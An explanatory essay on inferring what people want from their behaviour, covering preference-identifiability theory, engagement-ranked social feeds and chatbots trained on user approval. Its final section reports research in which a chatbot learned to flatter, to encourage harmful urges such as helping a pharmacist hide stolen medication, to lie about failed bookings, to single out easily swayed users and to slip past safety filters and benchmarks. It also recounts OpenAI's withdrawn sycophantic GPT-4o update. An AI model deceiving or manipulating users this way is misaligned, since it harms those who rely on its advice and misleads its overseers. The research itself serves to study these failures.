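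The software needs a rule that links wants to actions. If the rule is that people always choose the best option, a single slip contradicts it. Researchers therefore usually assume that people choose better options more often. The most common version is Boltzmann rationality:

P(option) = exp(β × value of option) / sum of exp(β × value) over all options

The number β measures how reliably the person picks the best option. At zero they choose at random, and as β grows they pick the best option almost every time. With two options and β set to 1, this is the Bradley–Terry formula again. If someone picks A over B 73% of the time, the data fit a gap in value of 1 with β at 1, or a gap of 2 with β at 0.5. The choices alone therefore can't show whether the person has a mild preference and chooses carefully or has a strong preference and chooses carelessly.

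Some ambiguity remains even if the observer knows β. A guest who keeps walking over to the bowl may want chips or like standing by the window next to it. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) gives the general result that behaviour fixes a reward function only up to a "state-dependent potential". Roughly, this is a bonus that the person gains on reaching a situation and loses on leaving it, so it never changes which course of action is best.

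Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show that such ambiguity does no harm while the environment stays the same, but can lead to wrong predictions in a new one. The host could learn more by moving the bowl away from the window. Rawat and Rust cite a 2021 proof that watching someone in two sufficiently different environments can determine their rewards, apart from a constant. But the proof assumes that the observer knows how the person turns wants into actions.

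### Planners and rewards

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop that assumption. They describe a person with three objects. The policy, π, lists what the person would do in every situation. The reward, R, gives a number for each action in each situation. The planner, p, is whatever turns the reward into a policy, including the person's skill, habits and biases:

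p(R) = π

An observer sees only π, so any planner and reward that together produce π are a possible explanation of the person. For a guest who eats chips whenever they are within reach, at least three pairs fit:

| Guest | Reward for eating | Reward for not eating | Planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational eater who likes chips | 1 | 0 | Picks the action with the highest reward |
| Perverse eater who dislikes chips | −1 | 0 | Picks the action with the lowest reward |
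| Eater with no preference | 0 | 0 | Eats, whatever the rewards are |

Someone could explain everything else the guest does in the same three ways. Armstrong and Mindermann also prove that every possible reward is compatible with every possible policy. The proof takes one line, because a planner that ignores the reward produces the same behaviour whatever the reward is.

Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer knows the guest's whole policy from the start, including what the guest does when the bowl moves. Watching the guest at more parties or moving the bowl therefore wouldn't show which of the three explanations is right, because all three predict the same behaviour.

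When a system acts on someone's behalf, its regret is the difference between the best result it could have achieved and the result it did achieve, judged by the person's real reward. Armstrong and Mindermann use an earlier theorem by Tom Everitt and colleagues to show that, whatever the system does, some reward that fits the person's behaviour gives it at least half the greatest possible regret. The system could therefore be badly wrong whether it refills the bowl or takes it away.

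### Why the simplest explanation does not help

When several theories fit the same data, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Any explanation of the guest's behaviour has to contain enough information to reproduce it, so it can't be much shorter than the shortest program that does so. The three explanations in the table are close to this minimum, because each is that program plus a few lines, such as "all rewards are zero".

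A realistic account of the guest would probably be longer, because it would also need to specify which actions are mistakes and how serious they are. Armstrong and Mindermann cite an experiment in which the digits of students' social security numbers affected how much they offered for wine. A realistic planner would need to include the size of that effect and why it differs between products. Views on what counts as irrational also vary between cultures, so someone would have to choose among them. This part of the argument is a conjecture that the researchers support only with examples.

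Another part of the argument doesn't depend on the conjecture. If every reward in a realistic account of the guest has its sign reversed, and the planner reverses them back, the predicted behaviour stays the same. The new account describes someone who hates everything the guest seems to love and pursues it anyway. It is only slightly longer than the original, so a preference for short explanations can't reliably distinguish what a person wants from its opposite.

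### How much the argument proves

The length of a program depends on the language it is written in. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that someone could invent a language in which the realistic account of the guest is the single character "0". They exclude such languages by requiring a "reasonable" one, in which basic operations such as reversing a sign take little space, but researchers have no agreed definition of "reasonable".

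This is a gap in the argument, but it doesn't give designers an easy solution. A language with short words for "craving" and "regret" would favour realistic accounts of people only because its inventor had already decided that those ideas matter.

The impossibility result applies to an observer who assumes nothing about human psychology, but every real host assumes something. Most people would rule out the perverse eater at once, because people don't generally pursue what they hate. Armstrong and Mindermann agree that people constantly judge what others want and often reach the same answer. They conclude that people must share premises about what counts as a real preference or a mistake, called normative assumptions, which behaviour alone cannot supply. They hope a few such assumptions will be enough for a system to learn the rest from data.

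The perverse eater is therefore not much of a practical worry. A designer will find it harder to tell someone who loves chips from someone who gives in to them, because both are common and no general fact about human psychology rules out either. The designer needs evidence about this guest and a view about which evidence to trust.

Looking inside the person's head might provide some of that evidence. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob and deciding to match his bet. She may want his money and think her cards are better, or she may want to flatter him by letting him win and think his cards are better. If Alice were a computer program, her code might show which, but only to a reader who knew what its variables stood for, and brain recordings present the same difficulty.

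### Assuming a known bias

One reply is to allow only planners with biases that psychologists have documented. Most work on inverse reinforcement learning assumes that people discount the future exponentially, so that a reward after a delay of t counts for γ^t of its full value, where γ is a number below 1. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) notes that hyperbolic discounting, which weights the reward by 1/(1 + kt) instead, is thought to fit human behaviour better.

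Suppose the guest values the chips at 5 and feeling well an hour later at 8, and k is 1 per hour. Three hours before the party, the chips count for 5/4, or 1.25, and feeling well counts for 8/5, or 1.6, so the guest plans not to eat any. At the bowl, the chips count for 5 and feeling well for 4, so the guest eats them. Exponential discounting can't produce this reversal, because the ratio between the two discounted values stays the same as the party approaches.

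Software based on hyperbolic discounting could explain both the plan and the eating, and infer that the guest cares more about feeling well. That inference depends on the normative assumption that the guest's values before discounting are what the guest really wants, and that the extra pull of the present is a mistake. An observer who thinks the guest's wants changed at the party could accept the same data and refill the bowl. Kleinberg and colleagues make a similar normative assumption when they model a platform's user as an impulsive self and a more reflective one.

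The assumed bias also has to be accurate. Skalse and Abate prove that even a small error in the assumed discount rate, or in the assumed effects of a person's actions, can cause a very large error in the inferred reward. They cite experiments by Lawrence Chan and colleagues in which more accurate models of human behaviour reduced such errors. Psychological research can therefore help even if it never produces a perfect model.

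Economists similarly fix the value of one option in advance. Rawat and Rust describe a 2026 study of serialised fiction in which Lee and colleagues set the value of stopping to zero, then estimated how much readers valued continuing. If a reader who stops gets some badly needed sleep, zero is too low. Rawat and Rust call this type of assumption "far from innocuous", because a model with the wrong assumption can still fit the behaviour perfectly.

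### Combining behaviour with speech

The host could also ask the guest what they want. A guest who says "please take these away before I finish them" gives the host good reason to think the eating is a lapse. But speaking is behaviour too, and a perverse planner could make that request as easily as it could keep eating. To rely on the request, the host has to assume that people's considered statements are a better guide to their wants than their other behaviour. That assumption is often sensible, but people also misreport their reasons and say what they think others want to hear.

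*Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) combines speech and behaviour in another way. A person first shows a robot how to do a task. When demonstrating how to carry coffee, for example, they might think about speed and forget about the laptop on the table. The robot then directs the person's attention to features that the demonstrations left unclear, and the person demonstrates again. The software gives the two sets of demonstrations different levels of rationality but attributes both to the same wants.

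That assumption is reasonable for coffee and laptops. It is less safe for matters of taste, since the students who analysed why they liked jams rated them differently. The researchers also chose the levels of rationality using simulated human feedback, so real people's levels may differ.

### Treating many kinds of act as evidence

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, propose a single method for learning from almost anything a person does. The observer works out what else the person could have done and what each act would mean for the robot's behaviour. It then assumes that the person chose by the Boltzmann formula, which makes acts with better results more likely.

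Someone who switches a robot off could have left it running, so they probably preferred a motionless robot to whatever it was about to do. Shoes lined up by the door are evidence that someone wanted them there. When a person punishes a robot, Jeon and colleagues infer that the person preferred the behaviour they had expected. This may be a better way to interpret a thumbs-down than treating it as a score.

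The method can also combine evidence from different acts. Suppose a robot is serving the chips, and the guest eats some and then switches the robot off before it can refill the bowl. Beforehand, the guest is equally likely to want more chips (a reward of 1 for more and 0 for none) or to want to stop (−2 for more and 0 for none). With β at 1 for both acts, the robot should put the chance that the guest wants more at 65%.

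But the robot's designers might think that people eat chips on impulse and switch off robots deliberately. If they lower β to 0.2 for eating and leave it at 1 for switching off, the chance that the guest wants more falls to 29%, even though the guest has done nothing different. The normative assumption is in the values of β, which determine how far each kind of act counts as an expression of what the person wants.

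The observer can also be wrong about the alternatives. The guest may have switched the robot off because it was noisy. Jeon and colleagues warn that a robot with a wrong model of people could end up with a worse reward function than a designer would have written by hand.

### What recent proofs require

Several proofs from 2025 and 2026 show when an observer can recover a person's preferences. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) covers people who are still finding out what they like, such as someone trying different genres of film. An observer who assumes only that the person's average loss from mistakes approaches zero over time can learn which option is best, but not how much better it is. If the observer also assumes that the person's choices follow the Boltzmann formula, the observer can work out the relative values of the options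 from how often the person chooses each one.

Mistakes are informative under this assumption, because people make fewer of them when more is at stake. *Learning to Recommend in Unknown Games* (2026) similarly concludes that an observer can learn people's utilities from noisy choices but not from perfectly rational ones. The guest who can't resist chips breaks the assumption by making the same mistake nearly every time. Software that expects random slips would infer that this guest strongly prefers chips.

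*Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (2025) tries to separate what people really value from irrelevant influences on their ratings. It proves that this is possible if everyone's ratings depend on all the genuine qualities and no irrelevant influence affects everyone. If all raters liked flattery, the proof would not apply, and the method could mistake flattery for a genuine quality.

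*From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies users who misjudge their own experiences. In its model, a user repeatedly picks from several options, each with a fixed chance of success, and learns from the results. If an option succeeds 80% of the time but the user fails to register a quarter of the successes, the user will treat it as a 60% option. An unbiased user whose options had these lower success rates would behave in exactly the same way, provided both users started with the same beliefs. Their choices alone therefore cannot distinguish the two users, and in simulations the researchers' classifiers did no better than guessing.

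An observer can sometimes learn more by intervening. Users with confirmation bias tend to see an option's failures as successes when they expect it to succeed. If the observer makes the option fail repeatedly, an unbiased user will give up on it, while a biased one will keep choosing it. In simulations, 16 forced failures in a row were enough to separate most biased users from unbiased ones. This test wouldn't detect the user who misses a quarter of the successes, because that user sees failures accurately.

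Biechy and colleagues say that 16 forced failures would be far too disruptive for real users and that designers should never fabricate outcomes. Their test also treats the objective success rate as what the user cares about. But someone who keeps returning to a restaurant that often gets the order wrong might be biased, or might just like the place.

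## What goes wrong when engagement is treated as preference?

A video app that ranks videos by how long people will watch them relies on the normative assumption that people want what they watch. Behaviour alone can't show whether this is true, and the same assumption about eating is false for the guest who can't stop eating chips. Kleinberg and colleagues, who introduced the chips example, also built a mathematical model of a platform that makes the same mistake. This platform aims only to make its users happy, so any harm it does comes from misreading what they want, not from chasing advertising revenue.

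### An impulsive self and a considered self

In the model, a person scrolls through a feed one item at a time, and two selves share control. The considered self decides whether to open the app, taking into account how the whole visit is likely to go. The impulsive self reacts only to the item on the screen. Four numbers describe a visit:

- *v* is the average value of an item to the considered self while it is still interested.
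- *W* is the value of what the person would otherwise do in the time an item takes, such as sleeping.
- *q* is the chance, after each item, that the considered self is still interested.
- *p* is the chance that an item appeals to the impulsive self, in which case the person goes on to the next item without deciding to.

At the start of a visit, the considered self is interested. This phase lasts 1/(1 − q) items on average, and each item is worth v − W more than the alternative. Once the considered self has had enough, the person would like to leave but can do so only when an item fails to appeal to the impulsive self. That takes another p/(1 − p) items on average. These give the considered self nothing, and each one costs W. Adding the two phases together gives:

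expected session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

expected utility = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

If the expected utility is below zero, the person doesn't open the app at all.

Suppose W is 1, v is 1.5 and q is 0.8. The considered self wants five items on average and gains 0.5 from each, for a total of 2.5. The platform then tries videos that are harder to stop watching but no better, which raises p. The last column of the table shows the utility of a session of the same length in which impulse plays no part and the person is interested for longer.

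| p | Session length | Utility | Utility if interest alone explained the length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 1.5 | 3.0 |
| 0.7 | 7.33 | 0.17 | 3.67 |

When p reaches about 0.714, sessions last 7.5 items and utility is zero. Beyond that point the user quits. The platform's records would show sessions getting steadily longer and then stopping altogether, a pattern that Kleinberg and colleagues call going "cold turkey". They also prove that if only p changes, the content that produces the longest sessions always leaves the user with zero utility.

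The platform can't tell from session length whether a change helps or harms users. If sessions grow from 5 items to 6, the videos may have become harder to stop watching, which lowers utility to 1.5, or more interesting, which raises it to 3. An A/B test that measures only session length gives the same result in both cases, so a company relying on it would adopt either change, even if it cared only about its users.

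### When engagement is a good guide

Watching more can be good for people even when impulse is part of the reason. A funnier video may be both better and harder to stop watching. Suppose v rises with p, from 1.5 when p is 0 towards 2.5 as p approaches 1. Utility and session length then increase together until p is about 0.55, where utility peaks at about 4. Beyond that, sessions keep getting longer while utility falls, and the person quits when p is about 0.87. A designer who had tested only the lower values of p would have good evidence that engagement tracks what users want, but would be wrong to rely on it at higher values.

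Kleinberg and colleagues prove that the most engaging content can differ from the most valuable in only two ways. It may be harder to stop consuming, or it may hold people's interest for longer while giving them less per item. For example, a series of ten tutorials holds interest for longer but gives less per video than one short video that could teach the same thing. If nothing on a platform is very hard to stop consuming and everything is about equally valuable, maximising engagement comes close to maximising utility.

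Designers also turned to engagement because ratings were scarce. According to Partnership on AI's *Beyond Engagement*, Netflix's early recommender used star ratings, but few people would rate everything they watched. By the mid-2000s, services such as Google News were using clicks to personalise their pages.

The best evidence in favour of ranking by engagement comes from experiments that remove it. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) reports on a workshop of 18 people, most of them from large platforms. Several platforms had kept some users on a mostly chronological feed, which shows the newest posts first, for months or years. Those users spent much less time on the platform and were less likely to keep using it. In a 2020 experiment, time spent fell by an average of 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram over three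 months. Cunningham (2023), in *Ranking by Engagement*, says platforms rank by engagement because of this effect on long-run use.

But these experiments don't isolate engagement, because the ordinary feeds also included many adjustments for quality. In an article for Lawfare, a group with two decades of experience working in and studying large platforms rejects the idea that companies optimise for engagement alone. A chronological feed is also a weak baseline, since it doesn't try to put the best posts first.

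### The Twitter audit

Mark Zuckerberg wrote in 2018 that people engage more with posts that come close to breaking Facebook's rules, even when they say afterwards that they don't like them. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) looked for a similar gap on Twitter in February 2023. Twitter's algorithm ranked posts by predicting ten kinds of engagement, including replying to a post and lingering on it for at least two minutes.

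The researchers recruited 806 users, who installed a browser extension that collected the first ten posts the algorithm would have shown each person and hid them from view. The researchers also collected the ten newest posts from accounts the person followed. Participants then judged all the posts in random order. Comparing the two sets helps separate the algorithm's effect from that of people's choices about whom to follow. If the algorithm's selections were angry only because people follow angry accounts, the newest posts would be just as angry.

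Posts picked by the algorithm expressed more anger, by 0.47 standard deviations, and more hostility to the reader's political opponents, by 0.24. By the usual rule of thumb, the first difference is medium-sized and the second is small. Readers felt angrier after reading the algorithm's posts (0.27), although they also felt slightly happier (0.12). After reading its political posts, they had a lower opinion of their political opponents (0.17).

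Participants also said whether they wanted Twitter to show them posts like each one. Overall, they rated the algorithm's choices only 0.06 standard deviations higher than the chronological posts, and they rated its political posts 0.18 standard deviations lower than the chronological ones. Twitter's own tests had found that people spent more time on the site with the algorithm, so it seems to have increased use while giving people little more of what they said they wanted.

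The audit covers one platform at one moment, and its participants were younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users in general. It also doesn't show that people engaged with the political posts on impulse. Someone may dislike a post and still read it deliberately, to find out what the other side is saying.

Replies may explain part of the gap, because people often reply to posts they object to. *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) collected the feeds of 715 American users of X in autumn 2024. It used a language model to label which of 19 basic values, such as caring or tradition, each post expressed, and compared these labels with the values users said they held. People tended to follow accounts that shared their values (average correlation 0.30), but among posts from those accounts, the algorithm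 tended to promote the ones that expressed values the user cared about less (−0.15).

Likes and reposts matched users' values fairly well, but replies matched them much less, and among Democrats the correlation between replies and values was slightly negative (−0.07). Epstein and colleagues cite evidence that X gives a predicted reply up to 27 times as much weight as a predicted like. A user who often replies to disagree may therefore see more and more posts they disagree with.

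That explanation still needs a direct test. The researchers had only 961 likes, reposts and replies from 149 people, and few of these were replies. The mismatch was also much larger for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04), and in a repeat of the study the figure for Republicans was slightly positive. X's algorithm may have favoured conservative posts regardless of what people replied to.

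### Ranking by stated preference

Milli and colleagues used answers from their user survey to simulate a different feed. They scored each post 1 if the user wanted to see more like it, 0 if the user was indifferent and −1 if the user did not want more. They then built the new feed from the ten highest-scoring posts out of about twenty. These posts were less angry, partisan and hostile than the algorithm's choices, and they made readers happier.

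The political improvement came almost entirely from removing posts that readers disagreed with. The new feed had fewer posts from the other side and less hostility towards the reader's own side, but about as much hostility towards the other side as before. So ranking by stated preference may favour views the reader agrees with. On Facebook, by contrast, Amanda Agan and colleagues found that ranking by engagement favoured people of the user's own race or religion, and that ranking by stated preference reduced the effect. Milli and colleagues suggest that people may favour their own political side partly by considered choice, and their own race more automatically.

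If they are right, a more reflective measure of what users want won't fix the problem, because users may endorse the one-sided feed. Milli and colleagues tried breaking ties in favour of less hostile posts, which greatly reduced hostility without adding posts from the reader's own side. But the judgement that hostility is bad came from the researchers, not from the users' ratings.

The simulated feed had only about twenty posts to draw on, and the algorithm had already picked half of them for engagement. A platform with thousands of candidates might find polite posts from the other side that users would welcome. Its task would also be much harder, because it can ask users about only a tiny share of posts and has to predict the rest, while Milli and colleagues knew how each person had rated every post. One company at the workshop reported a typical correlation of about 0.2 between its predictions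 and people's answers, so the predictions explained about 4% of the variation. Prediction also worked better for some subjects than for others.

Economists have traditionally trusted people's choices over their survey answers, partly because people may say what they think the questioner wants to hear. Someone might ask for more documentaries and never watch one. Buttons such as "show less like this" let people state preferences without a survey, but few people use them.

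Surveys can still provide information that clicks don't. If someone likes a photo of a singer at an awards ceremony, they might be interested in the singer, the ceremony or the dress, and a platform can ask which. Five of the seven platforms at the workshop already used surveys about individual posts. Participants thought adding survey answers to engagement data could make people more likely to keep using a platform, so platforms need to decide how much weight to give each.

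### Experiments that changed people's feeds

The Twitter audit measured reactions to single posts, and later experiments tested what happens when people use a different feed over time. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 4,965 American users to X's algorithmic feed or its chronological one for about seven weeks in 2023. Among people who had been using the chronological feed, switching to the algorithm raised engagement by 0.14 standard deviations but had no detectable effect on satisfaction with life. The model of the two selves would predict this result if the extra use came from impulse. But even a feed that people truly preferred might improve their lives too little to show up in such a broad measure.

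Switching the algorithm on also moved people's opinions on policy and current events in a conservative direction, while switching it off had no comparable effect in the opposite direction. Gauthier and colleagues attribute this difference partly to the accounts people followed. Users who saw the algorithm's posts began following conservative activists and kept following them after they left the algorithmic feed. This complicates the Twitter audit, which used posts from followed accounts as a record of people's own choices, because the algorithm may have prompted some of those choices.

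*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment that left X's algorithm running but rearranged its output. The researchers built a browser extension that moved political posts further down people's feeds if the posts expressed several attitudes such as hostility to the other party or support for undemocratic practices. After a week, participants felt about 2 degrees warmer towards the other party on a 100-degree scale. They also reported less anger while scrolling, by 5 points out of 100, but that effect had gone by the final survey.

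Piccardi and colleagues found no significant change in time spent, likes or reposts, which suggests that a platform could remove some of the anger without losing much engagement. However, people reposted 0.46% of the posts they saw in the altered feed, compared with 0.74% in the ordinary one, and liked 4.15% compared with 4.96%. With 727 people in this part of the experiment, those differences could be due to chance, but the study may also have been too small to confirm a real fall in engagement.

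In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test, with 9,386 people over six months around the 2024 US election. Their extension applied one of five new rankings to Facebook, Reddit and X. One ranking promoted posts that showed compassion or reasoning, and another inserted articles from credible news organisations. Taken together, the rankings reduced hostility between supporters of the two parties by 0.03 standard deviations. Time spent fell by 22 seconds a day on Facebook and 12 on Reddit but rose by 19 on X, so X's own ranking apparently didn't maximise the time these users spent there. The extension worked only on desktop computers, and most people use social media on their phones.

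Participants reported slightly worse experiences with the new rankings than with the ordinary feeds, by 0.04 standard deviations. The decline was largest for the ranking that added news and the one that showed posts challenging political stereotypes. Both added posts from accounts people didn't follow. Replacing engagement with a social goal may therefore reduce hostility but still give people less of what they want, and Stray and colleagues found no improvement in well-being to offset this.

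### Judging a feed by whether users return

In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, the impulsive self can prolong a visit, but the considered self decides whether to make one. Return visits should therefore provide information about the considered self's preferences that session length does not, especially if people differ in what else they could be doing.

Suppose half of an app's users have an alternative worth 1 per item, as before, and half have a better one worth 1.2. When p is 0.5, both groups use the app, and the second group gets a utility of 0.3 from each visit. When p rises to 0.7, the second group's utility falls to −1.3 and they leave. The remaining users now have sessions of 7.33 items instead of 6, so a company that looks only at their average session length sees an improvement. If it also counts the users who left, the average has fallen to 3.67.

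Cunningham and colleagues describe two company experiments with a similar split between short-term and long-term results. YouTube demoted videos it considered trashy or too much like a tabloid. Three weeks later, people were watching 0.5% less, but after three months they were watching more than a comparison group. Facebook did the reverse and removed some of its quality adjustments, including those against clickbait, for a random group of users. Those users were more active after a month but less active after two years.

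Companies typically test a feature for one or two weeks before deciding whether to launch it. With a test that short, YouTube would probably have rejected its change, and Facebook might have concluded that clickbait was good for users. Neither company measured utility directly, so the results show only that early engagement can be a poor guide to later use. They are still the best evidence that waiting to see whether people come back can reverse a decision.

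Arpit Agarwal and colleagues proposed a "System-2 recommender", named after a common term for deliberate thinking, that models when people return to a platform. They assume that a gripping but worthless video may bring someone back that evening, while a useful one makes them more likely to return for weeks. If the two effects fade at different speeds, software can estimate how much each contributed to people's visits and recommend the kind of content with the lasting effect. The researchers tested the method on simulated users, whose visits followed the pattern it assumes.

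A company that values future visits may also have reason to take more risks with its recommendations. *The Fault in Our Recommendations* (Besbes, 2024) presents a theoretical model of a platform that sees what people choose but not how much they enjoy it. Popular items reliably attract clicks, so a platform that optimises for engagement may never find the less obvious item that a particular user would love. This can happen even if no user acts on impulse. Showing a few risky items alongside the popular ones lets the platform learn from what the user picks. If it is patient enough, it can come close to the best possible result for both engagement and utility.

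Return visits are also a flawed measure of preference, since someone may open an app out of habit, because of a notification, or because all their friends use it. Kleinberg and colleagues leave habits out of their model and assume that people can accurately predict what a visit will be worth to them. Even then, a return shows only that the person expects the visit to be better than nothing. In the first example, the user still comes back when p is 0.7 and the visit is worth 0.17, although a less gripping feed would have been worth 2.5.

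Kleinberg and colleagues suggest several other ways to find out whether content is hard to stop consuming, such as asking people how long they had meant to stay. In the same example, people wanted 5 items and consumed 7.33, and a platform could calculate p from the difference. But the platform shouldn't simply reduce that difference to zero, since people who never open the app also have no unwanted use. In the example where gripping videos were also better, people were happiest with a feed that kept them for about one item more than they wanted.

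A platform could also insert a pause into the feed. People who are still interested will carry on, while those scrolling on impulse get a chance to leave. If many people leave, that suggests they had found it hard to stop scrolling. Some apps let users schedule these breaks. If more users turn them on as sessions get longer, they probably didn't want to spend the extra time.

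## What happens when chatbots are trained on users' immediate approval?

Ratings, like engagement, can be a poor guide to what people want, even though pressing a thumbs-up button is more deliberate than letting another video play. The essay writer who had asked for honest comments gave a thumbs-up to praise, but later wished the chatbot had been harsher.

A chatbot trained on users' immediate approval can become sycophantic, meaning it agrees with or flatters users even when doing so is inaccurate or against their interests. This can happen even if users only slightly prefer flattery.

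### How training amplifies a slight preference

Suppose a chatbot writes candid and flattering replies equally often, and people who see one of each choose the flattering one 55% of the time. By the Bradley–Terry formula, a reward model that fits those choices will score flattery about 0.2 higher. Developers then train the chatbot to earn high scores, usually with a penalty for moving too far from the way it wrote before. In a common version, the ideal result of this training is:

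new odds of flattery = old odds × exp(difference in score / strength of penalty)

With a penalty strength of 0.1, the odds of flattery rise from even to about 7.4 to 1, so the chatbot flatters in 88% of its replies. With a strength of 0.05, it flatters in 98%. People chose candour 45% of the time, but the trained chatbot rarely offers it.

Training on users' reactions can also reinforce whatever else tends to accompany them. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes a chatbot trained partly to earn "love" reactions, which users often give at the end of a conversation. The share of its messages containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.8% in the most heavily trained version, which sometimes said goodbye to a user who had typed gibberish. That version also asked about half as many follow-up questions.

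### Simulated users who reward bad advice

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested what a chatbot would learn if some users rewarded harmful replies. The chatbot started as Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model that already had safety training. Other language models played the users and rated its replies from 1 to 10.

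The researchers treated the highest-rated sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-ups and the lowest-rated sixteenth as thumbs-downs. They trained the chatbot to write more replies like the first group and fewer like the second, then collected new conversations and repeated the process. They did this in four settings.

| Setting | The user's situation | What the chatbot learned to do |
|---|---|---|
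| Therapy | Feels a strong urge to do something harmful, such as gambling | Encourage the urge |
| Booking | Wants a ticket, room or table, but the booking tool fails without the user seeing the error | Say that the booking worked, or talk the user out of it |
| Advice | Is unsure whether to try something risky, such as smoking | Leave out the drawbacks |
| Politics | Asks a question that hints at their views | Agree strongly, even with extreme views |

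The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training. In one therapy conversation, a pharmacist who gambled suggested selling medication from work and replacing it after a big win. The trained chatbot called the plan clever and told her to monitor the inventory closely so nobody would notice.

At first, every simulated therapy user rewarded harmful encouragement, which is unrealistic. The researchers then made only some users "gameable" in this way, while the rest rewarded sound advice. Even when only 2% were gameable, the chatbot learned to give those users harmful encouragement and everyone else appropriate advice. This won the most approval, because encouraging everyone would have lost the approval of the other 98%.

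The chatbot could tell the groups apart because each conversation began with a profile labelled "AI memory", similar to the notes ChatGPT stores. The profile gave the user's age, job, history and character traits. One gameable user's profile described an IT manager trying to give up smoking who tended "to follow suggestions without questioning". Other users' profiles implied that they made their own decisions.

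Follow-up tests, in which half the users were gameable, showed that the chatbot didn't need such an obvious clue. When the profiles differed only in the user's favourite colour, it learned to encourage people who liked red but not those who liked blue. In another test, both groups started with identical messages, so the chatbot could distinguish them only by how the conversation went. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of conversations with the others.

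Removing sensitive notes from a chatbot's memory might therefore not prevent this kind of targeting, because any stored detail could serve as a cue if it is more common among people who reward bad advice.

### Why the safeguards only partly worked

Williams and colleagues added standard safety examples to the training. Even when these made up 75% of the data, they did little to reduce the harmful behaviour. The examples may have taught the chatbot to behave well in general without changing what it had learned about particular users.

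The researchers also had another model, GPT-4o-mini, read the conversations and remove harmful ones before training. This often helped, but no version of the filter worked best in every setting. In the therapy and politics settings, the filter caught most of the clearly harmful replies, but the chatbot could still become harmful by learning from borderline ones. In the booking setting, filtering stopped the chatbot from lying about successful bookings, but it learned to discourage users from booking instead, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

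Published tests of sycophancy and toxicity often missed the harmful behaviour. When 2% of therapy users were gameable, the trained chatbot scored about the same as the original. Adding safety examples improved other harmful versions' scores without fixing their behaviour towards therapy users, so a company could wrongly conclude that its safeguards had worked.

These experiments can't show how many real people would reward advice that harms them, because the researchers decided how the simulated users would react. Some of the settings also rewarded bad behaviour unusually well. The booking tool always failed, and users who took the risky action in the advice setting had a good experience and rated the chatbot more highly afterwards. Williams and colleagues say they wanted to show that such behaviour could emerge, not how often it would.

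The training also relied almost entirely on approval, except when the researchers added safeguards. Companies usually combine approval with other measures of quality, which might limit its effects.

### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

In April 2025, OpenAI found that its other measures had not stopped an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, from being too eager to please. The update flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI released it over 24 and 25 April and had recognised the problem by 27 April. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on 28 April, which took about a day.

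OpenAI's first account of the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, says the company "focused too much on short-term feedback". According to its longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. It also changed the use of memory and newer data.

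Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the user ratings probably made the shift toward sycophancy larger. But neither account describes an experiment that removed only the ratings, so it is uncertain how much they contributed.

Before its release, the update generally did well in OpenAI's offline evaluations, which score a model's answers to prepared questions, and a small A/B test suggested that users liked it. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, though they were more concerned about tone and style than about sycophancy, which OpenAI had no specific test for at this stage. OpenAI released the update because users had responded well, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

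The A/B test could not have been much of a safeguard, because it measured thumbs ratings, preferences between pairs of answers and how much people used the model. A model that had learned to win approval through flattery should have done well on these measures. The testers, by contrast, were judging whether the model followed OpenAI's written guidelines.

### Do people rate sycophantic answers more highly?

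People seem to prefer a chatbot that takes their side in personal disputes. In one of three experiments in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026), 800 people each recalled a real conflict and discussed it with a chatbot for eight turns. One version of the chatbot endorsed what the person had done about as often as leading commercial chatbots would, and the other disapproved.

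People rated the sycophantic version's answers 9% higher in quality and were 13% more inclined to use it again. On seven-point scales, they also rated themselves about one point more "in the right" and about half a point less willing to repair the relationship. The other two experiments, in which 1,605 people imagined themselves in a conflict, had similar results. In letters that participants wrote to the other person, 50% of those who had received sycophantic replies apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of the others.

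Many participants described the sycophantic chatbot as objective or fair, so they may not have realised that they were rewarding flattery. The experiments compared flattery only with disapproval, so they can't show how far flattery made people more stubborn and how far disapproval made them more apologetic. Cheng and colleagues had tried neutral replies, but people often took them as agreement. In the live conversations, the chatbot had only one side of the story, so the disapproving version may sometimes have blamed the wrong person.

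*Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) compared versions of GPT-5.4-mini instructed to be objective, mildly sycophantic or strongly sycophantic with one given no such instructions. In a test where a simulated user kept pushing for a different answer, the objective version was accurate 81.9% of the time, the one without such instructions 59.6% and the strongly sycophantic one 8.7%.

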